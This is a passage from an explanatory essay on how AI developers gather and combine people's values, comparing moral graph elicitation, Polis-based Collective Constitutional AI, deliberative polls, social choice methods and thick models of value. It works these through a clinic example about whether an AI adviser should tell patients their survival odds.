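To make this easier to judge, GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other. In the parenting question, the person starts out wanting to instil discipline, realises that its purpose was to give a child a sense of achievement, and concludes that curiosity does this better. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether each person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the organisers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and label it with the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The cards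 and arrows together form the moral graph.

They use PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A. PageRank passes some of A's support on to D, even though nobody has compared D with B.

The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop among the arrows. About 89% of participants thought their own value was placed fairly. Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that people with relevant experience would influence the result without being appointed as experts. In 60 of the conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value on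 one question, and it was expressed in only 22% of those conversations.

In 2024 the team was training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether users would prefer it. All three researchers later co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) with a larger group. *Full-Stack Alignment* includes this way of describing values among several promising approaches, but calls the approaches as a whole "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

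### What becomes of a belief or a duty in the interview

Such an interview would represent Victor well, because the chatbot looks for values like peace of mind. It would represent Fiona fairly well. She opposes telling patients only because she wants to keep them alive, so the chatbot should set that opposition aside and write a card about helping patients know where they stand without endangering them. That card would not lead anyone to conclude that she wants patients to be ignorant.

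But the graph doesn't record her prediction that hearing the odds shortens lives. An AI model that followed her card would need its own estimate of whether the news was dangerous. If that estimate reflects the survival trial, the model will serve her better than her own vote would have. If experts still disagree, the company that trained the model has in effect chosen which of them to believe, and the graph doesn't show that participants disagreed about it too.

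Dora would have more trouble. When the chatbot asks what good her rule protects, she might say that it saves patients from careless predictions. That would be the professional body's reason for the rule, which Dora may not share, but the card would record it as one of her values. It would stay in the graph even after the professional body withdrew the rule.

In a similar case, an interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full, a participant began by saying that abortion is murder, that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain. Her answer contained a duty, a value and a factual belief. After asking several questions about her own life, the chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The card left out the baby's pain and the prohibition on killing.

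She objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot replied that her card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, which is hard to reconcile with building one graph from everybody's cards. She finally agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without showing her a revised card. Other participants later favoured a different value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success in getting past an ideological slogan, and it may be, but the interview also lost what she thought God required.

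### Voting on statements

Anthropic described a project called Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. As Klingefjord and colleagues explain, participants write statements about what an AI model should do and vote on one another's statements through a website called Polis. The statements with the broadest support become principles in the model's constitution. People agreed, for instance, that "The AI should be fun" and that "The AI should not give advice."

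Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that people who vote for the same statement necessarily share a value. Three people could vote for the statement about advice for different reasons. One may believe that AI models give bad advice, another may value working things out alone, and a third may think that only licensed professionals are allowed to advise people. If the models improved, only the first would have a reason to change their vote.

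Polis favours statements that appeal to people who otherwise vote differently, which stops one large faction from writing the whole constitution. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the assumption behind this the bridging hypothesis. It holds that a statement represents a group well if people with little else in common endorse it. But Fiona, Victor and Dora have little in common, so "The adviser shouldn't volunteer the odds" could do very well on Polis. The method may therefore reward the spurious unanimity that restricted Pareto conditions were designed to discount. People who otherwise differ do sometimes agree for the same reason, but the votes don't distinguish those cases.

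Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis votes, with 300 people in each, and asked participants what they thought of the process. Moral graph elicitation scored higher than Polis on every relevant question. However, the researchers designed moral graph elicitation themselves, and people can feel well represented even when their reasons have been misunderstood.

A deliberative poll deals with mistaken beliefs more directly. The organisers poll a representative sample, let the participants study and discuss the subject, and then poll them again. If the clinic did this and its participants accepted the survival trial, support for telling might rise from 30 to 60. The clinic would learn that 30 people had changed sides, but it wouldn't know that a factual belief was responsible, because the discussion might also have changed what people value. Revel and Pénigaud also point out that the organisers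 of these polls choose the options in advance.

ValuePrism, a dataset that Taylor Sorensen and co-authors introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), lists values, rights and duties separately. In a list like this, Victor's peace of mind would be a value and Dora's professional rule would be a duty, so a modeller could delete the rule without changing the value. Fiona's belief about survival isn't a value, a right or a duty, so it would need its own list. To use such lists for the adviser, the clinic would also have to find out how many people base their answers on each entry.

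| Procedure | What people report | What the organisers combine | Fiona's belief | Dora's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | The better of two answers | Choices | Hidden in her choice | Hidden in her choice |
| Polis | Statements, and votes on them | Votes, with more credit for agreement between unlike people | Appears only if someone submits it | Appears only if someone submits it |
| Deliberative poll | Choices before and after learning more | Choices | Open to correction, but not recorded | Open to correction, but not recorded |
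| Moral graph elicitation | What they attend to, and which values are wiser | Judgements about wisdom | Set aside as a means | Replaced by the good behind it |

### What goes into the calculation

Even if an interviewer collected every reason, the developer would need a method that could use them. Social choice theory studies ways of combining people's preferences, and in June 2026 Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, surveyed its use in training AI models. Most of the methods they cover take in just one kind of number, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to another. For the adviser, that number is

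$$P(\text{withhold}\succ\text{tell})=0.7$$

It is 0.7 in every row of the first table, whether the evidence would leave 70 people in favour of withholding or only 20.

The methods use such numbers in different ways. Some work like the Borda count. Another chooses at random among several answers when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Others keep the scores from being distorted when an AI model produces many near-copies of one answer.

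Some methods take in more than rankings. If half of the annotators choose each answer, the developer can't tell whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under suitable assumptions, the developer can tell these cases apart by asking each person for two comparisons or for the best of three answers. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. This information would help a developer avoid answers that a minority detests, but it wouldn't separate Fiona from Dora, who may feel equally strongly. The survey also mentions written feedback and AI systems that help groups draft shared statements, but its formal results are about preferences.

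One of those results is that a reward model can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers when it has to score all answers with the same limited set of parameters. Training optimizes the overall fit, so the model can get a unanimous comparison wrong if that comparison pulls the parameters in a different direction from most of the others. This problem is separate from spurious unanimity, because it can occur even when the annotators all agree for the same good reason.

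A framework from August 2026 comes closer to having room for all three. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give each person *n* a utility for action *y* in situation *x*:

$$u_n(y\mid x)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}\theta_n$$

Here *φ* is a list of the action's features, and *θ* is a list of weights for how much the person cares about each one. The utility is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Suppose the features are whether the patient knows her odds, how likely she is to die early, and whether the adviser breaks a rule. If the trial finds no harm or the professional body withdraws the rule, the designer can change *φ* without changing anyone's weights.

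The weights are hard to estimate. As in Lang and Forré's method, the designer would have to start from the features as Fiona sees them. Otherwise, her "no" would look like a dislike of patients knowing their odds. Wojtowicz and colleagues also treat each person's utility as that person's welfare, so Dora's respect for the rule would count as a benefit to her, as her Christmas shifts did.

### Recording why someone prefers something

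Edelman and colleagues think the trouble starts with the form in which developers record values. A ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. A written principle can say more, but it leaves an AI model to work out what kind of thing the principle is and when it applies. They propose "thick models of value", which would distinguish values and shared norms from things like addictions and passing fads, and would record how a person's values support one another. (The name refers partly to thick concepts such as "cruel".)

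The most useful part of this proposal for our purposes is that it records reasons. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a person who looks after their health *in order to* be there for their children. Fiona's record could show that she opposes telling patients *in order to* prevent early deaths, where "in order to" marks a factual claim that someone could check. Dora's record could show that she is following a norm, but it would also need to show whether the norm exists, since she may have misread the rulebook.

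Like Harsanyi's true preferences, thick models depend on somebody's standards, since someone must decide what is a value and what is a fad. Edelman and colleagues reply that the models limit what can count as a value but leave people free to choose among values, much as grammar limits sentences without deciding what anyone says. This reply is reasonable for addictive scrolling but less reassuring for the woman who cited God's commandment, because the categories' designers would decide whether she had expressed a value, a norm or a slogan.

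Asking better questions may achieve much of this with less effort. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish judgements about what makes an option better or worse from judgements about whether it is permissible. In their design, a machine first evaluates its options, then works out which are permissible, and then chooses. The clinic could likewise ask the public how good each option is and whether it is permissible, and add a third question about the facts.

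| | Which would be better for patients? | May the adviser volunteer the odds? | Does hearing the odds shorten lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | Withholding | Yes | Yes |
| Victor | Withholding | Yes | No |
| Dora | Telling | No | No |

Each of them now gives a different set of answers, without a long interview. The questions don't detect mixed reasons as well. Someone who fears for patients' lives and also values calm would give the same answers as Fiona, so the clinic should ask everyone who expects harm what they would choose if there were none.

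### Would people change their minds?

The count of 100 people was based on the assumption that everyone with a mistaken belief would change sides. Researchers asked roughly 1,000 American online workers for their views on subjects such as abortion, eating meat and border controls, and then asked whether those views would change if a relevant fact were different. Most of those who didn't think early abortion was immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious.

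The researchers chose the facts, so they may have missed the ones that mattered. Victor, too, would seem immovable to someone who asked him only about survival. People may also predict their own reactions poorly. Even so, the clinic shouldn't assume all 30 of its worried participants would accept the trial. If only half did, and the rule was real, withholding would still win 55 to 45.

The same people were more willing to defer to a good process. The researchers asked them to imagine a future society whose members were very intelligent, well informed and well meaning. On average, participants agreed that this society would make good policy through democracy, a debate between experts or long thought. They agreed less when told to assume that the process had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, but still agreed on balance. The only method they rejected in that case was following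 the opinions of their friends and family.

So a person who wouldn't revise a moral view might still accept a policy that contradicts it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they see, and most of these participants expected careful reflection to bring others closer to their own opinions. Trusting an imaginary society of wise people is also much easier than trusting a real company's consultation.

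Some people change their minds during an interview. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, spoke to 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney. Four changed an opinion as they talked. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their answers. Twenty people are too few to show how common this is, but a system that recorded only each person's first choice would have treated all of those opinions as settled and missed the changes, some of which may have been improvements.

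An interview can also produce reasons that played no part in the original choice. A man who hates bad news may say that he worries about survival because that sounds more responsible. The clinic could test this by showing him the trial. If he accepts the result but immediately finds another reason to withhold the odds, concern about survival probably wasn't behind his original choice. Testing a random sample of the 70 people would show how far the clinic could trust the reasons overall.

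### The interviewer's influence

An AI interviewer is cheaper than a human one, but an interview still takes longer than a click. Moral graph elicitation took a typical participant 15 minutes, so all 500 participants spent roughly 125 hours. Keswani and colleagues, who conducted their interviews themselves, paid each person at least $20, plus a bonus if the conversation went past 45 minutes.

The more serious problem is that the interviewer can influence the answers. Human interviewers do this too, but a hundred of them will have different biases, which may partly cancel out. If one AI model interviews everyone, its bias affects every answer in the same way. In moral graph elicitation, the model also chooses which values to pair and writes each story so that the change looks like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story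 can sway people. They could test this by showing half of the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction, from curiosity to discipline. If most people in each half approved of the change they read about, they would be responding to the writing.

### Who decides which beliefs and duties count?

Once the clinic has sorted people's reasons, someone has to rule on them. In the example, whoever decides what the trial shows can move 30 votes and whoever interprets the rulebook can move 20, while everyone else has one vote. A company that preferred a quiet adviser could call the evidence inconclusive and keep its majority of 70. Baum and Slavkovik make a related point about combining people's moral views. They argue that researchers who do this still have to make moral choices, such as who has a say and how to measure what people think, even though some hope the method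 will spare them from making such choices.

The clinic can limit this power by publishing all four rows of the table instead of a single corrected total. Anyone could then see that the result depends on the trial, and could dispute the clinic's reading of it. This fits Revel and Pénigaud's view that no procedure can discover one true will of the people, and that such results should guide decisions without binding anyone. The clinic could also show participants the evidence and let them vote again, instead of changing their votes for them. Those who reject the trial would keep their original votes. Their choice is harder to accept here than when Fiona was deciding about her own care, because a mistaken majority would keep information from other patients.

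Duties raise a further problem because a real rule may not apply to an AI system. The professional body may have written its rule for nurses and doctors without considering software. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in their method, which asks people how *they* would respond and then applies the answers to an AI model. If the professional body confirms that its rule covers only staff, Dora can keep following it at work and still vote for an adviser that tells patients their odds.

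Some of the 20 may have mentioned the rule only because it agrees with their own conviction that volunteering a prognosis wrongs the patient. The professional body can't release them from that conviction, and no trial or rulebook will prove it wrong. If the clinic switched their votes along with Dora's, it would be taking a side in a moral disagreement while claiming to correct a mistake about the rules.
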